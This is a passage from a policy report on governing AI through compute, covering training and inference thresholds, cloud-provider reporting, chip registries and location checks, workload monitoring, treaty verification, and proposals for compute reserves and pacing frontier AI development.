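One remedy is to define the threshold relative to the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning expect a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run to capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, within a range of 6 to 35. The caseload would be steadier, but the threshold would depend on a figure that companies often keep secret, and a developer could not be sure in advance whether the rule would cover a planned model. A model also does not become less dangerous because someone has trained a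 larger one. If a model trained with 10²⁶ operations could help build a weapon in 2026, it could still do so in 2028, unless society had improved its defences.

The threshold could reasonably be lowered as algorithms improve, or raised if evidence shows that models of a certain size are harmless. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review their thresholds at least once a year. One possible model they cite is the American programme that controls dangerous pathogens and toxins, which must review its list at least every two years.

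### Inference scaling

All these thresholds rest on the assumption that a model's abilities are more or less fixed once training ends. That assumption has become much weaker since OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, and often does better if it works for longer. A developer or user can therefore get better results from the same weights by using more compute for inference, which no training-compute threshold counts.

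Ord gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two ways of spending compute. Research suggests that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training. In the middle of that range, each factor of ten in inference is worth about 0.7 of a factor of ten in pre-training:

effective scale = powers of ten in pre-training + 0.7 × powers of ten in extra inference

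A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is at a tenth of the European threshold. With 10,000 times the usual inference, its effective scale is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, close to that of a model trained with 10²⁷ operations. It would need only about 27 times the usual inference to match a model at the European threshold, and about 720 times to match one trained with 10²⁶ operations.

The calculation is rough and depends heavily on the 0.7. With 0.5, the same 10,000-fold increase would bring the model only to 10²⁶. Many techniques also plateau, after which more inference brings no improvement, but OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, without plateauing. Extra inference helps most with problems that take people a long time or whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. It helps much less with other problems,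 so it cannot make a small model match a large one at every task.

Running a stolen model with 100,000 times the usual compute is expensive, which limits some dangers. But a person with one harmful goal may need only a few very good answers, and using that much compute on a few problems can be affordable even when using it for every customer would not be.

Regulators can't simply add inference compute to the training total. A developer knows how much compute went into training, but the amount used for inference varies with each user and question, so the same model could fall below the threshold in one use and above it in another. Ord suggests that regulators could keep the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for pre-training and add a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models that have had the post-training needed to make good use of long inference. This would still classify models rather than their uses,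 but officials would have to decide which kinds of post-training count, and Ord concedes that the rule would be more complicated and its boundaries less clear.

Developers can also use inference during training. For example, a reasoning model can write large numbers of proofs or programs, and the developer can keep the correct ones as training data for the next model. Ord thinks this could revive the growth of pre-training if a shortage of good data slowed it. The European count includes the computing used to generate synthetic data, so it would cover at least some of this inference, while Heim and Koessler's count would not because it includes only pre-training.

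As of September 2026, legal thresholds still did not cover inference compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the United Kingdom's approach to frontier AI, and finds that all three base their thresholds on training compute and attach no obligation to inference. The comparison is narrow because the American order was no longer in force and the British approach was not legally binding, but California and New York also define the models they cover by training compute. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, but the Commission would first have to learn that the model was unusually capable, which the threshold was meant to help it do early.

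Ansari also describes four ways, drawn from work by Pistillo and Villalobos, to get frontier abilities while staying below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or use far more inference than would normally be economical. European-style cumulative counting can address some of the first three if officials trace which earlier models went into the new one. Extra inference adds no training compute, so better counting of training compute would not reveal it.

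Ansari proposes governing inference directly instead. He rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting it, and finds that the basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. The ratings are his own, although a second person rated seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five. The technology works much better when the company running the model cooperates, and he judges none of the 20 adequate against a capable state that runs a model itself. Even a willing cloud provider would find inference harder to supervise than training. A customer training a model books thousands of chips for weeks, while inference arrives as a stream of small requests, many of them generated by software, and checking each one would expose what people ask.

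## Visibility into AI development through compute

A compute threshold has no effect until someone tells the government about a training run. Sastry and colleagues include this knowledge in visibility, the first of their three capacities, along with knowledge of which organisations matter most at the frontier. A court cannot penalise a company for skipping a mandatory safety test unless someone finds out. Officials also need visibility for forecasting, which the report compares to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and for treaties, because each party wants evidence that the others are complying.

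Tracking compute reveals more about AI development than deployment, because a single copy of a model runs on few chips and developers can often compress it to run on less powerful hardware. The report's four mechanisms would show officials, in increasing detail, roughly who has a lot of chips, who rents them, where each chip is, and what it is computing.

### Estimates from public information

The simplest mechanism imposes no obligations. Government analysts or independent researchers use company announcements, press reports and satellite images to work out who could train a frontier model. During the debates on the EU's AI Act, people used this kind of analysis to point out that the companies with the most compute were mainly American. Analysts can make similar estimates for whole countries, and can combine them with scaling laws and trends in chip prices to forecast who will be important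 in a few years. Some researchers have estimated how many operations it would take to train a model that does most intellectual work more cheaply than people do.

Epoch AI's count of the world's frontier AI chips gives an idea of how far public sources go. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI could place only 15% of the chips in a particular building. (That figure is older than the 46% coverage given earlier, which is a share of computing capacity and not of chips.)

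Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A million chips would fill fifty clusters the size of Amazon's 20,000-chip machine. Public estimates can therefore show that a well-known company is a serious contender, but the untraced chips would be more than enough to supply a contender that nobody has heard of.

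The report calls this method coarse and insufficient on its own. Knowing who has chips doesn't show what they are for, and governments may guess badly. During the Cold War, American analysts greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, and the supposed "missile gap" created political pressure to build more American ones. Sastry and colleagues fear the same pattern if countries invest heavily in compute without showing what it is for. They add that more transparency could sometimes speed up a race, presumably because a government might spend more if it learned that a rival was close behind.

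### Reporting by developers and cloud providers

Under the report's second mechanism, governments would get better information by requiring developers to report their largest training runs to a regulator and cloud providers to report customers who use a great deal of compute. Providers would also verify those customers' identities through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, as banks do. Providers matter because most developers rent their chips, so the owner of a data centre is often not the one training a model there.

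With both sets of records, a regulator could compare a developer's declaration with its provider's account of the same run. It could also study how much energy AI uses, and would know whom to contact after an accident. If investigators traced harmful output to a particular model, for instance, the provider hosting it could identify the customer responsible.

The main drawback is that the regulator's files would be extremely valuable, because they would show which companies and countries were ahead and might hint at how they got there. Sastry and colleagues expect spies to want the files, and they also worry that officials who leave to join a developer would take their knowledge with them. If reported details helped a rival rediscover a technique, a rule meant to limit dangerous capabilities would help spread them.

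*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), published the month after the report, describes the role of cloud providers in more detail. It proposes that they secure models and data against theft, keep records, verify what customers declare, and in some cases cut off customers' access. Airlines already do something similar when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. Cloud providers already have legal duties to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

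*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that providers can determine what type of job a customer is running and how much compute it has used, mostly from data they already hold. They cannot currently tell which training data a developer used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to its code and data. A provider could therefore check a developer's claim to have used 9 × 10²⁴ operations, but not its claim to have tested whether the model helps with biological weapons.

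Customers could also divide their work among providers. Egan and Heim (2023) suggested that a provider count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data. On the assumptions used earlier for GPT-4, a run at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 93.5 million H100 chip-hours, so a warning at half the threshold would come at about 47 million. A developer that split the run evenly among four providers would use about 23 million at each and trigger no warning. It would lose some efficiency, but only a regulator who added up all four accounts would notice the run.

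Cloud reporting is weakest where a developer owns its data centres. Meta, for example, supplies much of its own compute, so no independent provider could contradict its figures. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover companies that supply themselves, so that none can avoid reporting by calling the work internal. That closes the legal gap, but the company is then reporting on itself, which Heim and colleagues hoped to avoid. They warn that developers have growing incentives to obscure such reports.

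This part of the plan made little progress in the United States. Executive Order 14110 directed cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report those training very capable models, and Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers working at frontier scale. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after Biden issued it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still takes the order as proof that reporting by cloud providers is workable. This is generous, since he concedes that nobody tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if customers tried to cheat.

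The export rule on remote access brought back customer checks in November 2026, but these are meant to find Chinese ownership. A French company could train a very large model in the same data centre without counting towards the limit. In the EU and California, the duties that apply to large models as such fall on developers. Ansari surveyed American, European and British policy and found that every government relied on developers' self-reported compute figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

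### A chip registry

An international registry would track AI chips from the factory onward, regardless of who used them. Chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger, and auditors would check the ledger against the chips they found. The companies that assemble and test chips, and the cloud providers that install them, would confirm each step in the chain of custody. If a reseller in Singapore recorded the sale of 1,000 chips to a data centre and an audit found only 800 there, the auditors would know who last held the missing 200 and could hold that company liable.

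The ledger works only if auditors can tell one chip from another. Sastry and colleagues suggest adding a physical identifier to each chip during production, but say that nobody has settled how to do this cheaply without damaging the chip. One candidate is a "physically unclonable function", a circuit whose behaviour depends on tiny manufacturing variations, so that even the original factory could not make a second chip with the same response. This would resist tampering better than a serial number, which a smuggler could replace. A cheaper option is to visit the last reported owner and check whether the chips are still there, as export officers already do.

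A registry would miss "ghost chips", which a factory makes but never declares. Sastry and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a secret factory for chips near the state of the art, and think a known factory is unlikely to hide part of its output. To check, inspectors could install counters on a known factory's machines or look for undeclared purchases of materials. Koopmanschap and Barten share these doubts about secret factories for now, but expect them to become feasible if much simpler chips are ever enough for dangerous work. Even then, they think a factory should be easier to find than a small data centre.

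The report expresses hesitation about the registry because a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse it. It proposes keeping small users out by registering only certain chips, or only large quantities of them. It also notes that governments already track a good deal of private business. For example, an American company that receives more than $10,000 in cash in a single transaction must report it to the tax authorities.

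No government has yet agreed to such a registry, although it has become a standard part of proposals for AI treaties. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations, but only three would send inspectors to chip factories. CNAS (2025) proposed a national version, under which companies would notify the Bureau of Industry and Security whenever they exported, re-exported or transferred ownership of a controlled AI chip. The bureau would need more staff and better systems to use these reports. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the bureau's small budget and outdated technology were already hampering its checks in July 2026.

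### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A ledger records a chip's declared location, which may be false. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes smuggling schemes in which shell companies buy chips legally, relabel them, ship them to China and disappear, so an auditor who visited the registered address would find nobody to question. The shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time.

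The Chip Security Act is the most advanced attempt to require chip location checks by law. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025 and have since changed its terms. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes an early version that would have given chipmakers 180 days to introduce location checks. The Departments of Commerce and Defense would then have studied further features, such as protection against tampering, which the government could have made compulsory within two years. A version filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) that August would have given the Commerce Secretary a year to impose the location requirement and limited it to technology that was "feasible and appropriate" at the time of enactment.

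The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill would also require chip makers to tell the government when they have credible information that chips have reached forbidden users. Eastland describes the mechanism in the version that congressional leaders agreed to add to the defence bill as either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The choice could be significant because a customer's own inventory software is easier to fool than an independent location check.

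Infobae, relaying MIT Technology Review, lists three ways to meet the requirement: site inspections, sworn statements from companies, and signals that a chip sends when it connects to a network. Sworn statements are easy to collect, but a shell company that intends to disappear would readily sign one. In the signal method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

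Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server and cannot be in mainland China. A reply from Beijing would take at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip can appear farther away than it is but not closer. The check cannot determine a chip's address, and a slow reply proves little because networks are often slow. But if a server is close enough, an honest owner can use the check to show that a chip is not in a forbidden country.

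CSET compared the possible methods and judged signals and physical inspections the best two. Based on a cost-benefit analysis, it favoured signals, supplemented by a small number of inspections. The combination makes sense because a chip that stops sending signals may have been smuggled, broken or unplugged, and an inspection is needed to find out which.

The secret key is a weak point because a smuggler with the chip might extract the key and put it in a computer near the server, and that computer would then answer for the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead of by a stored key. The prototype's best result was 100% accuracy in re-identifying chips, though only in small-scale tests. A system for millions of chips would need an extremely low error rate, since one false alarm per thousand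 chips would lead to a thousand investigations per million.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act, saying its requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply, but had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

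Nvidia's products are better evidence. It introduced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, and on 30 November 2026 it announced that some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI would have to use it. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*, the tool verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reports, citing Reuters, that the software estimates location from signal delays, about as precisely as ordinary internet location services.

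This makes it hard to argue that location checks are impossible, but it doesn't show that they work against smugglers. Fleet Intelligence covered a little over 100,000 chips, roughly 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. Customers install the software themselves, and the new requirement applies to specialised cloud companies. The shell companies typically used for smuggling would have every reason not to install it. A law covering every exported chip would apply to them too, at least until they disconnected the chips.

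The scale of chip smuggling to China is disputed. In October 2026 Nvidia described the diversion that authorities and journalists had found as insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. Seven months earlier, the US Justice Department had charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. These are allegations, but a few cases of that size would matter to most Chinese developers. Even people who doubt that the act's checks would stop much smuggling have a reason to support them, because the act is meant to provide better information.

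Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which might serve an American company's local customers or belong to a training cluster that an intermediary runs for Chinese clients. The objection is correct about location checks. IAPS addresses it by separating checks on where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. The Chip Security Act covers only the first. It also would not let anyone disable a diverted chip, which is a more contentious power.

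### Monitoring workloads

The report's last visibility mechanism is workload monitoring, which aims to identify what chips are computing. A chip receives only a long series of very basic instructions, so it is difficult to work out a job's purpose from them. The full contents of the job would reveal its purpose, but they may include personal data or trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues therefore warn that a crude version would be impractical and could be disastrous for privacy and human rights. They look for ways a developer or data centre could show an inspector a few relevant facts and keep the rest secret.

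Billing records already set an upper limit on the compute a customer could have used, so a provider can often rule out a very large training run without seeing the customer's code.

Other clues could distinguish training from inference. A cluster serving customers needs constant internet traffic, while one training a model usually reads data stored on site, and its chips exchange a great deal of data with one another. Ansari describes classifiers that researchers trained to recognise such patterns in records including the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which comes from a university computing centre. The classifiers used the cluster's power consumption and network traffic, along with each machine's processor and memory use, and identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs.

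A classifier that is right 95% of the time, for both AI training and other jobs, would still flag mostly the wrong jobs if training were rare. If 100 of every 10,000 jobs at a provider were training, it would catch 95 of them but also flag 495 of the 9,900 others, so only about one flagged job in six would be training. A regulator could remove most of the false alarms by looking only at jobs that use thousands of chips. A more serious problem is that nobody has systematically tested whether customers could disguise their training as something else. Classifiers also become less accurate when a run is spread over several providers.

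Ansari rates each method of monitoring by how close it is to practical use:

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Billing and usage records | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Usable now | Omits privately owned data centres |
| Workload classifiers | Whether a job resembles AI training | Usable now with cooperative customers | Untested against evasion |
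| KYC checks | Who is renting the chips | Near-term | Customers can divide work among providers |
| Power monitoring | A large, steady demand for electricity | Usable now for rough detection | No published rate of false alarms |
| Counters inside chips | Number of operations performed | Needs research | No working prototype |

Power monitoring illustrates how much these methods depend on size. Training BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, drew an average of only about 150 kilowatts, roughly what fifteen of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 systems would draw. A utility would have trouble distinguishing that from the demand of a medium-sized business. At larger sites, AI training could be hard to tell apart from climate simulations and other scientific computing, which also draw a lot of power for long periods.

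More reliable evidence would have to come from the chips. In a scheme the report takes from Shavit (2023), chips would help keep a secure log of their work, which the developer would later show to inspectors. Each entry would carry a cryptographic signature so that inspectors would detect any later changes. The log would provide evidence only about chips the inspectors knew of, which is one reason workload monitoring also needs something like a chip registry.

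Jia and colleagues (2021) developed "proof-of-learning", a way for a developer to show that it did the training it declared. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, and a checker repeats some stretches of the training to see whether each saved copy leads to the next. If a developer divided a run into 100 stretches and faked ten of them, a checker who repeated 20 at random would have about a 90% chance of hitting at least one fake. But this would cost a fifth as much as the original training, which for a frontier model means millions of dollars. The checker also needs the weights and the training data, which are what the developer most wants to protect. Sastry and colleagues suggest that regulators could also require developers to tie such proofs to a particular data centre, which would show how much of its capacity had gone into training and how much remained unexplained.

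Counters inside chips would cost less to use once they were developed. Nvidia's H100 already has some that record operations, memory use and power. Ansari considers these the weakest option against a determined cheat, because they were designed for debugging and anyone who controls the chip's basic software can access them. A stronger design would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip. Nobody knows how much this would slow the chip down. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If work began at the end of 2026, that would happen between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.

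### Verification between rivals

A regulator can order a company to open its records, but one government cannot order another to. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a technical paper on verification, cites US Vice President Vance's answer to an interviewer's question about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. If each country could verify that the other had paused, it would have less reason to fear pausing alone.

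The report includes "trustworthy verification" among its research directions. It describes a dilemma in which more thorough inspections also reveal more of the host's sensitive information. Someone who enters a data centre to count chips may also learn how the developer has connected them. According to the report, monitoring workloads with present techniques would probably be too intrusive for states to accept from one another. It proposes studying how severe this trade-off is and which technical or institutional arrangements could ease it. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same difficulty, and researchers in that field developed "information barriers", which can confirm that a warhead has the properties its owner claims without revealing the design.

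In their July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any hardware large enough to be used to break an agreement must be under control. In their approach, inspectors must make sure that known facilities follow the rules, that new chips go only to known facilities, and that no existing facility remains hidden.

Known facilities are, on paper, the easiest to monitor. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras could watch the site while instruments measured its power use and network traffic. If doubts remained, the operator could cut the electricity so that the chips could not run. Methods such as proof-of-learning would then mainly serve to let permitted work continue, which makes governments more willing to sign an agreement. New chips are also manageable while so few factories can make them. If every new chip were under control, inspectors would have to find hidden chips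 only once, when the agreement began.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for those hidden chips to fail first, because detection becomes unreliable below about 10,000 H100s. Three of the proposed agreements they compare would regulate much smaller clusters. Two would set limits equivalent to roughly 1,000 and 100 H100s at peak speed, and the strictest would begin at 16 chips. Because a search can't reliably find clusters that small, the strictest agreement would depend on honest declarations, informers and sales records for most of the sites it covered.

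Counters and proofs of training would help most with a treaty between rivals, but Ansari finds that they are also the least mature. He thinks researchers could make the task easier by trying to detect tampering rather than prevent it, since a state with physical possession of a chip can probably defeat any lock on it eventually. He proposes hardware that shows evidence of tampering, like the seals of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can't stop anyone from diverting uranium but let inspectors see that something has happened.

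Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only technical feasibility, so they do not cover what governments would do after finding a broken seal. They also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which a government would need to know before agreeing to the kind of pause that Vance was asked about.

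## Allocation of computing power

Allocation is the second of the three capacities that Sastry and colleagues describe. Once officials know who has chips, they can try to influence who gets more of them. This works because other projects can't use the computing time that a government gives to one project.

Free computing time is an unusual subsidy. Many economists think governments should give people money rather than goods, since a university laboratory with cash could buy chips or hire a programmer, whichever it needed more. The paper mentions this debate without settling it. The case for giving compute seems strongest when chips are scarce, because a laboratory with a modest grant may then be unable to buy any.

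Allocation also requires officials to judge in advance which projects are likely to do good or harm. The authors call allocation a "blunt tool" for this reason.

### Favouring beneficial uses

Sastry and colleagues suggest directing compute to neglected work in climate, agriculture, energy, public health and education. Companies build what customers will pay for, which includes many useful things but leaves out some that benefit everybody a little. Non-profit and academic projects are often outbid by rich companies for a limited supply of chips. Governments, charities and some companies already give computing time to groups that cannot afford market rates.

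"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" argues that governments could achieve more by choosing which technologies to support. The underlying principle, which Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) call "differential technological development", is that people should influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that those that reduce risk come before those that create it. For example, a government might fund a safer substitute for a risky technology, or a model that finds and repairs security holes in software before models that exploit them become common.

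The principle matters for compute governance because the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls over time. An ability that takes thousands of AI chips today may later need only small clusters or ordinary computers, which governments could not control without intruding on nearly everyone. The authors call such hardware "ungovernable" compute. They propose using the more powerful, governable chips in the meantime to build defences against its eventual misuse, particularly in cybersecurity and biosecurity. To spread these defences, a government could subsidise the inference needed to run them, or require developers who used subsidised compute to publish their defensive tools.

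This plan works only if a defence exists and people adopt it. A model that repairs security holes does not protect a hospital that never installs the repairs. The same model might also help an attacker find holes, so publishing it could do harm. The paper itself warns that extra compute is wasted on a group without the skilled people to use it, and that charities and universities need oversight too, since public money has sometimes paid for unjustifiably risky research.

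Officials who reserve compute for safety research must also be able to recognise such research. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects regulators to find it very hard to separate safety research from research on making models more capable, because most projects mix the two. To avoid this problem, its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposed requiring AI companies to publish the code and results of everything they run on the reserved compute. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with every competitor.

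Too much publication could make the research less useful, because companies would keep their production code out of the research. AI Futures Project would therefore begin with about 5% of a company's compute, allow some exceptions to publication, and raise the share to perhaps 25% once the arrangement seemed to produce safety research without advancing capabilities much.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also from August 2026, prefer a lighter version. They would set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous. If a developer crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are unsure whether the policy's benefits would outweigh its downsides, partly because a government might implement it badly.

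### Redistribution between and within countries

Redistribution can take compute away from countries, mainly through export controls, or give it to them, which is the form Sastry and colleagues concentrate on. A handful of countries, mostly in the Global North, host the vast majority of the large cloud companies' data centres. If AI becomes one of the century's most important technologies, countries without these data centres may fall further behind.

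Reserving chips for poorer countries would do little by itself, because a data centre also needs specialists, water and a lot of electricity. The authors suggest long-term technical and financial help, like the support countries already receive for civilian nuclear power. Several governments could also build a shared facility. Either would take years, so in the short term cloud companies might reserve part of their existing capacity for developers in the Global South at a subsidised price. This would require rules on who qualifies and a way to stop others from claiming the discount.

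Positive redistribution can conflict with security. A government worried about smuggling would rather send chips to countries whose officials can police them, but those countries tend to be richer, so a rule excluding states with weak enforcement would mostly exclude poor ones. The authors respond that rich countries should help others strengthen their institutions. They also cite opposing views on whether wider access makes international agreement easier. Wider access increases the number of parties who must agree, but it could also bring more countries into the discussion and make AI development in those countries easier to see.

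Within countries, the main gap is between industry and everyone else. The authors cite this gap as one reason many AI professors now work full-time or part-time for companies, which leaves fewer people to train doctoral students, do research without commercial value or check companies' claims. Most major developers belong to Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or have a compute partnership with one of them. The United States and the United Kingdom set up public programmes, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and the AI Research Resource (AIRR), partly to narrow the gap between industry and others. The EU's counterpart is its supercomputing programme, EuroHPC.

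A government can build such machines itself or buy researchers credits from a commercial cloud provider. Credits are quicker to arrange and draw on the provider's experience, but they send more business to the companies that already dominate the market. For any country except the United States or China, credits may also mean relying on foreign suppliers, with the risk of espionage, price rises or political interference.

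Public machines would have to be very large to put researchers on equal terms with the companies. The Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. A public programme with 5,000 equally fast chips would take about seven to ten years to do the same training, even if it gave all of them to that one project. On the earlier assumptions about H100s, even GPT-4 would take about five months, and nobody else could use the machine during that time.

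Public programmes cannot give universities a realistic chance of training a frontier model unless governments spend about as much as AI companies do. They can do much more for researchers who study or test existing models, because that work takes far fewer chips. It would also help check companies' claims, provided the companies give outsiders access to their models.

### Quotas and the compute reserve

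Governments have probably already changed the overall pace of AI development. Subsidies for chip factories lower costs and help manufacturers expand, and governments could add tax relief or buy chips directly. Sastry and colleagues expect public money to have less influence as private investment grows.

Slowing AI development would deprive society of large benefits, so it needs strong reasons. The authors mention three that others have offered: developers may not be able to protect their models from terrorists or hostile states, safety research may fall behind capabilities, and society may not be ready for the changes that AI brings.

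The simplest method the paper discusses is a quota on the number of AI chips that manufacturers may produce each year. This would limit the compute available to developers and slow its growth. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think governments could go further and halt production, because it depends on so few companies. These include ASML and TSMC, as well as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only makers of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor, and no other company can yet do it at a comparable scale.

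A quota would raise chip prices and hurt buyers who already struggle to afford them. The largest developers could outbid universities for the remaining chips, which would work against the aims of NAIRR and AIRR. Frontier development might then slow less than the rest of the field. A quota would also discourage investment in factories, so if a government later lifted it, extra chips might take years to arrive.

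In theory, chipmakers might welcome a quota, since limiting output can raise profits, as it does for a cartel. The authors doubt they would, because the market has so few sellers that they can already charge high prices, so a further limit would probably cut their profits and provoke lasting opposition.

As an alternative to a quota, the paper proposes a "compute reserve". A government, or several together, would buy most or all of the most advanced AI chips at market prices, then control how fast they reached developers by reselling them or renting out time on them. Manufacturers would still have an incentive to expand. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the government give its own orders priority. The reserve's operator could refuse large sales to buyers it had not vetted, which a quota alone does not allow.

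The authors compare the reserve with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the oil cartel OPEC and central banks. The reserve's operator might meet every six months to review the safety evidence and decide how many chips to release. In their example, it fills only half of each order from the previous six months and holds the other half for at least six more months.

A small calculation shows what such a rule would do if the reserve released the held chips after exactly six months. Suppose developers have 100 units of compute and order 40 more every half-year:

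| After half-year | Stock without a reserve | New units released | Stock with a reserve | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 140 | 20 | 120 | 20 |
| 2 | 180 | 40 | 160 | 20 |
| 3 | 220 | 40 | 200 | 20 |
| 4 | 260 | 40 | 240 | 20 |

From the second half-year, developers receive 20 units of their latest order plus the 20 that the reserve held back from the previous one. Their stock then grows by 40 units each half-year, as it would have without the reserve, so they stay 20 units, or about three months, behind. If orders instead grew by half each time, from 40 to 60 to 90, the gap would widen from 20 to 30 to 45 units but stay at about 15% of the stock they would otherwise have had.

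The reserve therefore causes a single delay of about three months. To lower the rate of growth, it would have to keep adding to its own stock. If it released only 30 of every 40 units, its stock would grow by 10 units each half-year. After five years, governments would have paid for a reserve of 100 units, as many as developers had at the start.

Those chips would also lose value. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, and the price of old chips falls to match, a chip loses about 15% of its value in six months and about 80% in five years. The operator could recover some of the cost by renting out the held chips for graphics, low-risk AI or a joint research project. But it would then have to monitor their use to make sure nobody was training a frontier model.

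A reserve that bought most of the supply could push up prices, although such a large buyer might be able to negotiate discounts. It would need a lot of money to start. Its managers would have power over how fast a whole technical field advances, which the authors say societies rarely give to policymakers. The authors leave open whether anyone should have that power.

Neither a quota nor a reserve would take away chips that developers already have, or stop them from finding better algorithms. Both would also be weak if a country's rivals did not adopt them too.

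### Calls to pause or pace AI

The most direct attempt to turn this into a plan is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments halt the training of models above a compute threshold while allowing work below it. The plan combines limits on chip production with export controls, a global register of chips, customer checks and limits built into the chips.

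The white paper argues that a pause would fail if any of these parts were missing, because governments need to set rules, prevent breaches and check compliance. For example, a production quota cannot show whether someone is misusing chips that already exist. The paper proposes that experts lower the compute threshold when tests show that developers can reach the same general ability with less compute. It acknowledges that some of the technology is not ready, and it describes what a pause would require without assuming that governments want one.

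In July 2026 employees of the leading AI developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter to the US government that supported preparing a slowdown (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). A day later it had more than 1,200 signers (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed the letter.

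The open letter from frontier lab employees, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, does not mention chips, data centres or computing power. The signers fear that AI companies will soon automate AI research and that capabilities will then advance faster than people can understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing that work, but do not call for a slowdown now, which probably made the letter easier to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that it played down the danger, but thezvi thought its ambiguity was deliberate and right.

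The letter can therefore count as evidence that many people at the frontier want a way to slow down, but not that they favour quotas or a compute reserve. The proposals that followed brought compute into the discussion. The AI Futures Project would require each company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. A company with 100,000 chips could then use at most 5,000 of them to improve its models as it liked. It would keep most of its revenue, and the government would not have to buy or withhold any chips.

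Requiring a company to use 100% of its computing power for customers would amount to a pause, since none would be left for training. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose this with very little preparation, whereas the signers of the letter wrote that the world lacked the tools for deliberate pacing. They differ partly because one government can regulate its own companies more easily than the world can agree on a common pace.

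Auditors would need to work inside the companies to verify that the customers were real. A company could also collect its customers' conversations and train on them later, which the group would forbid. A fixed share slows progress most at low levels of capability, while the group thinks extra time would be most valuable later. The group would eventually prefer to limit the risk each company creates, as estimated by independent assessors, although this is harder to do well.

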